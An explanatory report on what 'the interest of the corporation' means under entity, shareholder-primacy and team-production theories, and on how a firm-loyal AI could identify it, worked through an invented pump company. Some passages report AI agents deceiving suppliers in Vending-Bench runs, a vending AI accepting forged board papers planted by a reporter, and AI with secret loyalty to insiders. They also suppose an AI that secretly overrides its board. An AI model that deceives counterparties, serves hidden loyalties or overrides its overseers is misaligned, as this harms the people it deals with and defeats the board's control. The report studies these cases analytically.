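# Whose Interest a Corporation Has: Entity, Shareholder-Primacy and Team-Production Accounts as Targets for a Firm-Loyal AI

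## Corporations, their boards and AI told to serve the firm

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It owns property, borrows money, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, and it carries on when its founders leave or die. It can act only through people, so company law places duties on them, usually worded as a duty to act in "the best interests of the corporation". Lawyers and economists have disagreed for about a century over what those words refer to, which this report calls the corporate interest. It might be the interest of the legal person itself, of its shareholders, or of everyone who has put money, skill or effort into the business.

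The disagreement now matters outside the courts, because companies are handing more of their work to AI systems and someone has to decide whom those systems serve. One option is a firm-loyal AI, which is instructed to serve the corporation rather than the particular person giving it orders. Such a system must be able to identify the corporate interest, at least well enough to detect when an executive presents a private wish as the company's.

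### Who owns, owes and decides

Ferriby Pumps, Inc. is an invented company that makes pumps for water utilities. Like many large American companies, it is a Delaware corporation. Ferriby itself, not its shareholders, owns its workshop, machines and designs, although people often say that shareholders "own the company". The law professors Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued against this way of speaking. They wrote in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999) that corporate assets belong "not to shareholders but to the corporation itself", which was already settled law on the narrow question of who holds title to the assets.

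What the shareholders own is shares. Ferriby has one million of them. Ruth Calder, the chief executive, holds 100,000, and some three hundred outside investors hold the rest. A share carries a vote in the election of directors and a part of the residual claim, which is the right to what is left after everyone with a fixed claim has had their money. Ferriby's bank has a fixed claim. It lent the company $4 million, which makes it a creditor, and it can never collect more than the loan agreement promises. If the owners of all these claims cashed them in today, the split would depend on what the business turned out to be worth:

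| Value of the business | Bank receives | Shareholders receive | Each share receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | nothing | nothing |
| $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | $6 |
| $13 million | $4 million | $9 million | $9 |

If the $10 million figure is right, that is Ferriby's firm value, the combined worth of all financial claims on it. Its equity value, the worth of the shares alone, is $6 million. Shareholders receive any gain in firm value and bear the first $6 million of any loss. The bank bears any further loss because shareholders have limited liability. If firm value fell to $3 million, the bank would be $1 million short and could not collect the difference from the shareholders' own savings.

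Ferriby also employs thirty machinists. Most have spent years learning to build its designs, and that skill is a firm-specific investment, meaning it loses most of its value outside the firm. Ferriby pays them more than any other employer would. Economists call the excess a rent, and over the rest of the machinists' working lives it comes to about $50,000 each, or $1.5 million in all. The table above does not include this rent.

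Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Ferriby's five-member board consists of Calder and four people from outside the company. Under the statute's default rules, three directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two votes can be enough to commit the company. Every director must be a natural person, so an AI cannot sit on a Delaware board, and a firm-loyal AI at Ferriby would always work under a board of human directors. Calder's authority as an officer comes from the bylaws and the board's resolutions.

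Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them with or without cause, though by default they need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders cannot instruct the board to open a second workshop or to keep the first. According to a textbook chapter on Open Casebook, a site for law-school materials, every American state has an equivalent of this Delaware rule.

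### To whom the duties run

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, people who must use their power for someone else's benefit, not their own. The standard formulas leave it a little open whose benefit that is. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its company law, says directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, says they must protect the corporation's interests and act in the stockholders' best interests. Even the statute's test for a deal in which a director has a personal stake refers to fairness to both the corporation and its stockholders.

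Usually the "and" creates no conflict, because what helps Ferriby helps its shareholders. But shareholders can have an interest that the corporation does not share. In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932), the Harvard law professor E. Merrick Dodd gave the example of courts stopping directors from issuing new shares to shift control of a company, even where the issue did the company itself no harm.

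Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and Delaware courts step in only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and keep their own interests out of their decisions, and it forbids breaking the law for profit. A Delaware charter may shield directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not of the duty of loyalty.

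Around ordinary decisions the courts have put the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and the board acted with due care and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess the decision, even one that turned out badly. Suppose Ferriby's board spends $2 million on a new pump and nobody buys it. The shareholders have lost money and have no case. (How much room this leaves a board to say what serves the corporation is a large question of its own.)

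Now suppose Calder sells Ferriby a worthless machine for $500,000 through a side business she owns. The statute would probably have protected her if she had disclosed her interest and won the approval of informed directors with no stake in the deal, or of the other shareholders, but she did neither. Ferriby is the injured party, so the claim belongs to it, and its board would ordinarily decide whether to sue. But Calder sits on the board, and her colleagues may not want to sue her.

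The law's remedy is the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually after asking the board to act or showing that asking would be pointless. The money recovered goes to the company, so an investor with 1,000 shares who wins back the whole $500,000 gains about $500. The suit fits more than one theory of the corporate interest, because the claim and the money belong to the corporation, but as long as Ferriby is solvent, only a shareholder can start the case, and a machinist who works there can't.

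### Why anyone would want an AI loyal to the firm

Lawsuits come late and are expensive. Companies have always had another safeguard, because a chief executive needs other people to carry out instructions and some of them will say no. Ferriby's bookkeeper might refuse to record the worthless machine at $500,000, or might call an outside director.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens when that safeguard is lost. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has checked power throughout history, and argue that advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. They do not think this would happen by default, since they expect pressure to make AI follow laws and ethical norms as well as orders. They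 think it could still happen, because leaders have reasons to push for it and the authority to push hard, and because it is hard to specify what an AI should do when law, instructions and morality conflict.

In one illustration, an AI developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management says these would harm productivity and rejects them. The system will therefore carry out legal but wrong instructions that the engineers it replaced might have refused.

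Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing about seizures of state power, and about AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. But the mechanism they describe can also operate in an ordinary company, without military force or superhuman AI. It requires only that work once done by people who could refuse passes to systems that do not refuse. At Ferriby, an AI would take over the bookkeeper's job and record the machine at whatever value Calder gave it.

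Forethought recommends several remedies to AI developers, including published rules of conduct for their models, audits for hidden loyalties, and security that holds even against senior executives. Another approach is to make an AI loyal to the institution, which is appealing because the AI would then have roughly the same duty that the law already imposes on an officer. A firm-loyal AI at Ferriby would refuse to book the machine at $500,000. It would not need a theory of the corporation to do so, because paying Calder for nothing harms the legal entity, the shareholders and everyone else with a stake in the business.

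### The chief executive who says it is for the company

Less blatant requests are harder to judge. Calder tells the AI to draw up a contract that closes the workshop and moves manufacturing to an outside supplier, saying that this serves the company. The shares would rise from $6 to $7 each, a total gain of $1 million. The bank's loan would be as safe as before. The machinists would lose their jobs and the $1.5 million in rents that came with them. Would the closure serve Ferriby?

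On shareholder primacy, the account on which the corporate interest is in the end the interest of the shareholders, it does, by $1 million.

The entity view holds that a corporation has interests distinct from those of any group of people in it. The deal would leave Ferriby richer, smaller and dependent on a supplier. Whether that is better for Ferriby depends on what is good for a company itself.

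Blair and Stout's account starts from team production, in which several parties invest in producing something together and no one can say which part of the output each produced. They see the board as the head of a "mediating hierarchy", a governing structure that settles disputes among members of the corporate team. They count shareholders, executives, rank-and-file employees and possibly creditors as members. The team loses $500,000 by the closure if a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, but it gains if a shareholder's dollar counts for more than one and a half times as much as a machinist's.

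So Calder's sentence is true on one account and, given equal weights, false on another. On the third, its truth depends on a decision about what Ferriby is for. If the AI has no fixed meaning for "the company", she can supply whichever meaning suits her. She could defend the opposite step just as easily. If she wanted to keep the workshop open because she likes being the head of a large plant, she could say that skilled and settled staff are the company's real strength, and the AI would have no better grounds for doubting her than before. A usable target would have to rank the two steps without a further choice by her, and be hard for her to manipulate.

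Calder's office can also influence the decision through the figures, because it estimates the gain to the shares and the loss to the machinists. Referring the matter to the board is sensible, and the decision is legally the board's, but the directors read papers that officers prepare. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely on such papers in good faith, though *The Delaware Way* adds that they should read them critically.

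In Forethought's example of such a request, the chief executive of an AI company demands unrestricted and unmonitored use of the most capable systems, saying that this would raise his or her productivity or reduce the company's legal liability. Both reasons appeal to the corporation's interest, and either might be true. Forethought also warns of AI with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve an institution while it works for someone inside it. An AI with an honest loyalty to an undefined "firm" could also end up working for an insider, even if no one had tampered with it.

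### Berle and Dodd

Scholars usually trace the modern dispute to a version of this argument between two American law professors in the *Harvard Law Review* during the Depression. Adolf Berle of Columbia began it in 1931 with an article on corporate powers as powers held in trust. He worried that investors in large companies had become too scattered and ill-informed to control the managers. His remedy was a strict rule that managers may use their powers "only for the ratable benefit of all the shareholders as their interest appears". "Ratable" means in proportion to their holdings. *Corporate Power in the Public Eye*, by Moore and Rebérioux, quotes the rule from the book Berle published with Gardiner Means in 1932.

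In his 1932 reply, Dodd agreed that managers were diverting profits to themselves and that the law should stop them, but he thought it was a mistake to respond by insisting that companies exist only for shareholder profit. The law already required railways and utilities to serve the public on reasonable terms, and he saw opinion moving towards treating all business that way. He argued that shareholders who had never seen the factory would not develop a professional conscience about it. Managers might, but they would need legal freedom to act on it.

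Dodd turned to the corporation's separate personality to give managers that freedom. If the company is a real unit, and not merely a name for its shareholders, its managers are fiduciaries for the institution. But he saw that they would still serve only the shareholders if the institution's sole function were to make money for them, so he also had to claim that it could have wider purposes. He borrowed the best formulation of the problem from Owen Young, a General Electric executive who considered himself the trustee of an institution and asked, "If I am a trustee, who are the beneficiaries of the trust?" Young's answer was his fifty-odd thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, and the customers and general public.

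Dodd acknowledged that managers who want to keep their power have a motive to present themselves as guardians of every interest the company affects. He also allowed that serving groups with conflicting interests might be impossible and might give managers "dangerous powers". He said his question was whether the law forbade them to try, and he thought it did not.

Berle (1932) found Dodd's case sound as economics and social theory, and had made it himself two years before, but he objected that in practice no one was holding managers to their wider responsibilities. He argued that weakening their duty to shareholders would make their power absolute for all practical purposes, and that they would use it to enforce their own claims. He wanted to keep the duty until somebody could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Dropping it sooner, he thought,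 would hand over the economic power of the great companies with "a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all".

That reply is the closest the early literature comes to the problem of Calder and the AI. Berle argues that a duty to one identifiable group gives outsiders something to check, which a duty to everybody may not. His argument does not depend on shareholders deserving more than machinists do. A duty to shareholders may be harder to check than he suggests, however, and Berle did not regard it as a permanent answer. Moore and Rebérioux read his rule as a stopgap.

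Later writers have treated Berle as the father of shareholder primacy and Dodd as the father of corporate social responsibility. Bratton and Wachter, in *Shareholder Primacy's Corporatist Origins* (2008), call this a misreading. They argue that both men believed companies had public obligations and were debating how to respond to the Depression, when many people expected the government to organise industry for the common good. Both men also changed their minds. Dodd went back on his position in 1941, and in 1954 Berle conceded that, for the moment, the argument had come out "squarely in favor of Professor Dodd's contention". Stout quotes this passage in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) before describing how shareholder primacy returned from the 1970s on.

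Berle's concession was narrower than it sounds. A 1970 review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that he had been describing what managers did in practice, while the rhetoric of their legal duties still favoured stockholders. Berle's talk to company lawyers in December 1954, *The Large Corporation as an Institution and Some Legal Results*, supports this. He told them that about 135 corporations controlled 45% of American manufacturing output, and that the public now expected adequate supply from them at prices it did not regard as exploitation. His example was the steel industry. After the President threatened to intervene over shortages, steel companies added some thirty million tons of capacity in about five years. This pressure was political. Berle said that a legal method of holding a company to such expectations, the enforceable scheme he had asked Dodd for in 1932, "has not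 been worked out".

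## When a target is definite and hard for insiders to manipulate

Berle wanted a scheme of responsibility that was clear and reasonably enforceable, and a firm-loyal AI needs a goal with much the same qualities. It needs a definite target, one that ranks the available decisions once the facts are known, without anyone having to make a further choice. The target should also be hard for insiders to manipulate. Insiders are the executives, directors and controlling shareholders who can shape a company's decisions or the information behind them. They can manipulate a target if they can change how it ranks decisions by choosing its beneficiaries, weights, time horizon or input data.

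Five questions help in judging any proposed goal:

1. Who counts? It might be shareholders only, or creditors and employees as well.
2. How are they weighed? A dollar to a machinist might count the same as a dollar to an investor, or less, or more.
3. Over what period? A plan can lose money for three years and make it back in ten.
4. From whose data? Someone has to estimate the gains and losses.
5. Who rules on disputes? People will disagree about the answers to the other four.

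A human director can leave some of these questions open until a hard case arises, but software that acts on a goal needs the answers beforehand. Otherwise it will take them from whoever is giving it instructions.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its bank balance at the end. Nothing has to be weighed against that balance because it is the only measure that counts. The simulation supplies the figures, so nobody has anything to dispute.

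Company law is much looser. Under the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006), a director must promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", the members being the shareholders. The director must also "have regard" to other matters, including the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. The official commentary on the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) calls this "enlightened shareholder value" and notes that the list is not exhaustive. Shareholders therefore come first, but the section sets no weights, no end date for the long term and no source for the figures. The director must do what he or she "considers, in good faith", to be best. If Ferriby were British, Calder could probably defend either closing the workshop or keeping it.

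In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2010), the economist Michael Jensen argued that a list of interests without weights cannot guide anyone. Nobody can maximise in more than one dimension, he argued, so purposeful behaviour requires a "single-valued" objective. He is right that a definite target needs a single value, but this does not settle whose interests count. The combined gains of shareholders, creditors and employees are also a single number, once someone has decided how to add them up.

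### Goal, authority and limits

People arguing about corporate purpose often confuse the goal, the authority to interpret it and the limits on pursuing it. In May 2022 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that publishes restatements of American law, approved a definition of the corporation's objective. The objective, as CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) quotes it, is to "enhance the economic value of the corporation" while obeying the law. This wording sets a goal, enhancing value, and a limit, the law, but doesn't specify who decides which plan enhances value.

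Limits are necessary because a definite goal can still be the wrong one. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three recent models started with $500 and were told to make as much money as they could in a simulated year. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The models had not misunderstood the goal, since keeping goods without paying for them does raise the closing balance.

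A company can lose control of its AI even when the AI's goal is clear. In late 2025 a version of Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, with instructions to generate profits. A reporter, Katherine Long, showed it a document purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission of "fun, joy and excitement". She also gave it forged board papers that suspended all for-profit vending and the approval powers of a second AI, which was acting as chief executive. The AI chief executive eventually accepted the forged decisions, and everything in the machine became free.

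Long had impersonated the people entitled to change the goal, rather than persuading the models that free snacks were profitable. The models in the experiment, which Anthropic said had fewer guardrails than its customers' versions, have long since been replaced by newer ones. Anthropic wrote that in this phase of the project the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. Even a much better model would need a way to check that a board resolution is real, and at Ferriby the resolutions would probably arrive through Calder's office.

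The same separation matters for people. Francesco Costa chaired Spring Media, the British parent of a group that did creative work for fashion and luxury brands. The company and its investors had agreed to work towards a sale by the end of 2019, and the board left the sale to him. Costa thought a later sale would bring more money, so he kept the other directors away from the process and let them believe it was on schedule. The pandemic then ended any prospect of a good sale. The trial judge summed up his state of mind as "they will thank me in the long run". Because Costa sincerely believed he was serving the company, the judge found no breach of the duty to promote its success.

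The UK Supreme Court disagreed in July 2026, in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)*. Lord Briggs (2026), who gave the judgment, accepted that courts should respect a director's genuine view of what is best for the company. But he said that judgment about the company's business belonged to the board as a whole, deciding by majority if necessary, and that good faith governed how a director acted as well as what he thought. Costa had a permissible goal, but he pursued it by taking over the board's authority and deceiving it. Briggs treated both faults as breaches of the duty to promote the company's success, so English law does not separate a director's goal, authority and honesty, though an instruction to an AI probably should. A firm-loyal AI would repeat Costa's conduct if it worked out a better plan than the board's and pursued it secretly.

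A clear goal also gives outsiders little protection if insiders have the last word on what it requires. Lipton (2024) points out in *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* that a rule of maximising shareholder wealth is easy to state but that courts cannot realistically enforce it. Judges struggle to tell a strategy that failed from one that was never meant to make money, and under the business judgment rule they rarely try. Lipton says that practical enforcement therefore comes from the company's structure, including shareholders' exclusive right to choose directors.

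Conversely, a vague standard can be hard to abuse if an outsider applies it. In 2013 David Murdock, who ran the fruit company Dole and owned about 40% of it, offered to buy the rest at $12 a share. A committee of independent directors negotiated for the other shareholders and needed forecasts from management. Murdock's right-hand man, C. Michael Carter, supplied a set that cut the third year's EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, from $211.9 million to $169.2 million. The next day he gave Murdock's banks a more optimistic account at a meeting he had not mentioned to the committee. The committee recognized that its forecasts were unreliable but could not fully correct them. It negotiated the price up to $13.50, and the outside shareholders narrowly approved the deal.

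Because Murdock was on both sides of the deal, he and Carter had to show a Delaware court that it was entirely fair, a test with no formula. Laster (2015), in *In re Dole Food Co., Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, was willing to assume that the $13.50 price fell within a fair range. He still held the two men liable for $148 million, or $2.74 a share, because their fraud had kept the committee and the shareholders from deciding with full information. The vagueness of "fair" did not help Murdock because the court decided what it meant.

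Laster, the outsider in this case, had advantages that an AI inside a company would lack. He heard nine days of evidence, had more than 1,800 exhibits, and ruled nearly two years after the deal closed. The committee learned who had attended Carter's meeting with the banks only because of the lawsuit. Laster also said that Carter "nominally worked for Dole, but he really worked for Murdock", which is the problem a firm-loyal AI is meant to solve.

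### Three plans for Ferriby

Suppose that a few years later Ferriby has borrowed more. Amounts from here on are in units of $100,000. Ferriby owes its creditors 60, or $6 million, and its board is considering three plans.

SAFE moves part of the manufacturing to a supplier and makes the company worth 100 for certain. KEEP THE PLANT leaves all the work in Ferriby's workshop, preserves more of the well-paid jobs, and makes the company worth 95 for certain. GAMBLE stakes the company on one new pump, which is as likely to fail as to succeed. If it succeeds, the company is worth 180, of which creditors take their 60 and shareholders the other 120. If it fails, the company is worth 10 and the creditors take all of it. Employees' rents are 10 if the pump succeeds and nothing if it fails.

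The figures for GAMBLE in this table are expected values, the average of its two outcomes:

| Plan | Creditors | Shareholders (equity value) | Firm value | Employee rents | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 60 | **40** | **100** | 10 | 110 |
| GAMBLE | 35 | **60** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| KEEP THE PLANT | 60 | 35 | 95 | 25 | **120** |

The team total adds the employees' rents to firm value, weighting every dollar equally. GAMBLE maximizes equity value, SAFE maximizes firm value, and KEEP THE PLANT maximizes the team total.

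All three measures are definite targets, because anyone with the table can work out which plan ranks highest on each, whatever Calder thinks. We therefore can't use definiteness to decide which of them is the corporate interest. Compared with SAFE, GAMBLE gives shareholders 20 more, creditors 25 less and employees 5 less. Someone who thinks the corporate interest includes paying the company's debts will say that choosing by equity value leads to the wrong plan, however exact the arithmetic.

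The example also exposes an ambiguity in the American Law Institute's definition. "The economic value of the corporation" seems to mean firm value, but under the same provision, the benefit in common-law jurisdictions is for shareholders. An AI following the first phrase would choose SAFE, while one following the second might choose GAMBLE. The article on CLS Blue Sky Blog calls the Institute's description of the objective "confusing and flawed".

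### How large a false report would have to be

Now suppose the table's figures are true, but the AI sees only what Calder's office reports. The next table shows how much one reported figure must change before a different plan comes out best on each measure. In it, *p* is the reported chance that the new pump succeeds, and *r* is the reported rents under KEEP THE PLANT.

| Measure | Choice on true figures | True input | When the choice changes |
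|---|---|---|---|
| Equity value | GAMBLE | *p* = 0.50 | SAFE wins if 120*p* is below 40, so *p* is below one third |
| Firm value | SAFE | *p* = 0.50 | GAMBLE wins if 10 + 170*p* is above 100, so *p* is above about 0.53 |
| Team total | KEEP THE PLANT | *r* = 25 | SAFE wins if 95 + *r* is below 110, so *r* is below 15 |

Calder still owns a tenth of the shares, so GAMBLE is worth $200,000 more to her than SAFE. If the AI's target is firm value, she only has to overstate the pump's chance of working by three percentage points. That would be very hard to catch, because a single failure can't show that the chance was 50% and not 53%. If the target is equity value, she has no need to lie, because GAMBLE already scores higher on the honest figures. Equity value is harder to manipulate here, but that hinders someone trying to stop the gamble, who would have to get the estimated chance below one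 in three.

To defeat KEEP THE PLANT on the team total, Calder must hide 10 of the 25 in rents, or 40%. Even a lie that large could be hard to detect, because rents do not appear in a company's accounts, and estimating them means guessing what each machinist could earn elsewhere. Dole's committee could compare Carter's forecasts with those from the previous December. Nobody at Ferriby would have an earlier record of rents to compare with Calder's figure unless the company had started keeping one.

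Calder could also leave the rents alone and report the plant's firm value as 84 instead of 95, a cut of less than 12%. SAFE would then win by 110 to 109. Or she could change the weights without changing any data. If a dollar to an employee counted only a quarter as much as a dollar to anyone else, SAFE would win by 102.5 to 101.25. A fair test of a target has to look for the easiest of these manipulations, because an insider would use it.

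Carter's cut of about 20% at Dole was to a profit forecast rather than a valuation, but it gives a rough idea of what a determined insider may try. A 20% cut to the value of a successful pump would lower it from 180 to 144, and GAMBLE would still have the higher equity value, by 42 to 40. The same cut to the value of SAFE would be more than enough to stop it from having the highest firm value. A 20% cut to the firm value of KEEP THE PLANT would reverse the ranking by team total.

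These margins depend on Ferriby's invented figures and don't establish anything general about the three measures. Equity value, for example, seems hard to manipulate here because Ferriby has debt. Without the debt, equity value would equal firm value, SAFE would score higher on both, and the same small exaggeration of the pump's chances would reverse both rankings.

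## The corporation as an entity with interests of its own

Each of Ferriby's three plans came out best on one measure, and all of those measures add up money that belongs to people, whether shareholders, lenders or machinists. Supporters of the entity view think the board should instead ask which plan is best for Ferriby itself, because Ferriby owns the workshop and owes the debts, and its directors owe their duties to it.

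The case for this view usually starts from the corporation's status as a legal person. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The law treats Ferriby as a person with rights.
2. Whatever can hold rights has interests, which those rights protect.
3. Ferriby's interests are its own, because its rights do not belong to its shareholders or to anyone else.
4. Directors owe their duties to Ferriby, so they must serve Ferriby's interests and not those of any group of people.

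It is settled law that a company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. In *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), Salomon, a London bootmaker, had sold his business to a company whose shares he and his family owned. When the company failed, its liquidator wanted Salomon to cover its debts, but the House of Lords refused. Lord Macnaghten said that the company was in law "a different person altogether" from the people who had formed it (quoted in Watson 2021, *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*).

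The problem is the claim that whatever can hold rights has interests. Maritime courts let a repair yard sue a ship over an unpaid bill, and nobody concludes that the ship would be better off winning. Ferriby does have interests in a thin sense. When Calder sold it a worthless machine for $500,000, Ferriby was $500,000 poorer, whoever its shareholders were. But a board can't tell from this what use of the money would be good for Ferriby. More money is good for Calder because she can use it in her life, and Ferriby has no life of that kind.

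### Real persons and useful fictions

One way to fill the gap is to argue that organised groups are persons in fact, whether or not the law recognises them. Otto von Gierke, a German legal historian of guilds, towns and other associations, defended this real-entity theory in the late nineteenth century against lawyers who held that a corporation was a fiction and that only the state could create one. The English historian F. W. Maitland, who translated part of Gierke's work in 1900, summarised him as holding that a German fellowship was "a living organism and a real person", which acted through its officers as a man acts through his brain and hands. In a 1903 lecture, Maitland said that when *n* people form an organised body, lawyers must see *n* + 1 persons unless they want to reduce the group to its individual members.

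The theory mattered a great deal to churches, trade unions and towns, because if the state grants a group its personality, the state can also take it away. But the theory addressed whether groups exist independently of the state, so it gives little help to a board choosing between two plans. Maitland counts the group as one more person alongside its members, but his count doesn't establish what would be good for that person.

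The American philosopher John Dewey made the classic reply in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926). In law, he wrote, "person" signifies what the law makes it signify. Lawyers had used each theory of the corporation's nature to defend opposite conclusions, which suggested to him that the theories did not determine the conclusions. He wanted courts to consider the consequences of giving a group a particular right or duty. On Dewey's approach, calling Ferriby a person does not settle any of three separate questions: whether it can sue, whether its shareholders must pay its debts, and whose benefit its directors should seek.

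The legal philosopher Lon Fuller was blunter, remarking in a passage that Watson also quotes that he may treat all the hams hanging in a butcher's shop as a unit because they hang in the same shop. A company is far more organised than a row of hams, but Fuller is right that people can treat things as one for convenience without discovering a new being with needs.

Dewey's reply leaves open whether a corporation has interests for some other reason, and people can still give directors a goal for the whole company on practical grounds. In *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) defend such a goal. They reject the claim that corporate personhood generates a purpose independent of the objectives of the people involved. But they conclude that a corporation's purpose should by default be to maximise the economic value of the firm, because a stated purpose helps investors,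 employees and others decide which companies to join and on what terms.

### Goals without a welfare

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a better argument for taking the entity seriously in *Group Agency* (2011). It starts from how groups make decisions. Suppose three Ferriby directors, enough for a quorum, agree that the company should move work to a supplier only if the supplier is both reliable and cheaper:

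| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is it cheaper? | Move the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

If the directors vote on each reason and adopt the conclusion those votes imply, Ferriby will move the work, although two of the three think it shouldn't. If they vote only on the conclusion, Ferriby will keep the work while holding views that imply the opposite. A board that wants its positions to stay consistent over the years will sometimes have to adopt one that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group with suitable procedures can be an agent in its own right, which acts on its own goals and beliefs about the world and whose attitudes are not a simple tally of its members' attitudes.

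This supports much of what Gierke wanted to say, without talk of organisms, but it does not show that things can go well or badly for Ferriby. List and Pettit's example of a very simple agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. The robot has a goal, but it is no worse off if a cylinder stays on its side. They hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other sentient creatures, so they would judge a company's rights by what those rights do for individuals.

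Group agency also offers less protection against insiders than it seems to. If a firm-loyal AI inferred Ferriby's goals from its board resolutions and its officers' decisions, Ferriby's interest would be whatever its decision procedure produced. The board could never be wrong about that interest, and Calder could determine it just by controlling the procedure.

### What could be good for Ferriby

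Defenders of the entity view can drop the claim that companies have welfare and still tell directors to treat the company's condition as their goal. They then have to say what a good condition is. Writers and judges give at least three answers, often in the same sentence.

On the survival reading, a company does well if it lasts and grows. GAMBLE fails this test because half the time it leaves Ferriby unable to pay its debts. SAFE and KEEP THE PLANT both leave it comfortably able to pay, so survival is no reason to prefer either. Growth doesn't help much, because SAFE gives Ferriby a higher market value while KEEP THE PLANT gives it a larger workforce and workshop. If the AI's instructions don't define "growth", Calder can pick a plan first and then a measure that favors it.

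On the firm-value reading, a company does well if the combined value of all the financial claims on it is as high as possible. That value is 100 under SAFE and 95 under GAMBLE, so SAFE is better. This target is definite, but raising the new pump's reported chance of success by three percentage points would still make GAMBLE rank higher.

On the composite reading, the company's interest is some combination of the interests of everyone it affects. If the combination covers only creditors, shareholders and employees, and every dollar counts equally, KEEP THE PLANT wins by 120 to 110. Most versions reach further, to customers, governments and the environment, and none of these appears in Ferriby's figures. Without a list of who counts and a set of weights, the composite reading doesn't rank the plans at all. (Blair and Stout's version, in which the entity stands for a team of investors of various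 kinds, comes later.)

### Keay's two-part model

Andrew Keay, a professor of company law at Leeds, made the most detailed attempt to turn the entity view into instructions for directors. He calls it the entity maximisation and sustainability model. In *Ascertaining The Corporate Objective*, Keay (2008) defended it as the goal companies ought to have and largely set aside the question of what a company is, so Dewey's objection mostly does not apply to it.

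Under the model, directors must maximise the wealth of the entity, meaning the long-run market value of the company as a whole, and sustain the company as a going concern. Company wealth is broader than profit. *The Ultimate Objective of the Corporation*, the University of Leeds' summary of his research project, notes that profit is not always the measure of it.

Keay (2017), in *Board accountability and the entity maximization and sustainability approach*, compares the company to a sole trader, who runs a business for personal benefit but usually benefits others too. The company owes something to each of its investors, but nobody owns it, and he calls it "an end in itself". The comparison is imperfect because a sole trader eventually spends the profits. If Ferriby chose SAFE and then paid a dividend of 10, its value would fall from 100 to 90 and its shareholders would gain 10 in cash. A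 director who took the goal of maximizing the entity's wealth literally would never pay a dividend. Keay does not intend this, and his 2011 book on the model covers how a company should allocate its profits, but the allocation needs a reason beyond the entity's own wealth.

At Ferriby, the two tasks work better together than either does alone. The survival requirement rules out GAMBLE, and SAFE then beats KEEP THE PLANT on market value. The requirement also stops a small lie about the new pump from working. If the AI may consider only plans that give Ferriby at least a 90% chance of survival, then to get GAMBLE considered Calder would have to report the pump's chance as 90% when it is really 50%. Adding three points would not be enough. But Keay's formula doesn't specify a percentage, and whoever sets it decides how much risk the company may take. If Calder wanted to keep the large plant,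 she could also still do so with a smaller lie, because overstating the value of KEEP THE PLANT by a little over 5% would put it ahead of SAFE.

Keay rejects making directors accountable to the company itself, because a board can account only to someone independent of it. Since the board acts for the company, directors who answered to the company would seem to be answering to themselves. As he describes accountability, the board gives accurate information, explains and justifies what it did, takes questions about its reasons, and may then face consequences.

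His more ambitious proposal is an accountability council for large public companies. Shareholders would appoint half its members and employees the other half, as on the supervisory boards of large German companies. The council might meet only twice a year, but it could demand reports, inspect the books, bring in experts and remove directors. Its members would have to act in the company's best interests. He also wants to let anyone with an interest in the company ask a court for permission to sue on its behalf. With that permission, a machinist at Ferriby could start a derivative suit, which Delaware law now reserves for shareholders.

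The council would help with Calder's figures, because it could send its own accountant into the workshop. It is less clear whether it would serve the entity. Keay suggests following the German practice of letting shareholders appoint the chair, who has the casting vote in a tie, and he makes the council answerable to the shareholders' general meeting. He sees the danger in this and proposes that shareholders should owe the company a duty when they act in that role. Keay (2016), in *Board Accountability and The Entity Maximisation and Sustainability Approach*, says the same about his simpler alternative, in which the board answers directly to the general meeting. It would probably work only if shareholders had to vote for the company's good and not as they pleased. Hopt (2024), in *Corporate Purpose and Stakeholder Value*, says Keay is well aware of how hard it is to combine managers' discretion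 with accountability.

### Micheler's organisation and Watson's fund

Two later scholars have revived the older question of what kind of thing a company is, with nearly opposite answers. Eva Micheler argues in *Company Law: A Real Entity Theory* (2021) that companies are real because organisations are. People in an organisation take up roles, follow routines and absorb a culture, and they act differently than they would alone. These patterns outlast the individuals. On her account, company law supplies the procedures through which an organisation can act for itself, and lawyers are wrong to reduce it to a set of contracts among investors and managers.

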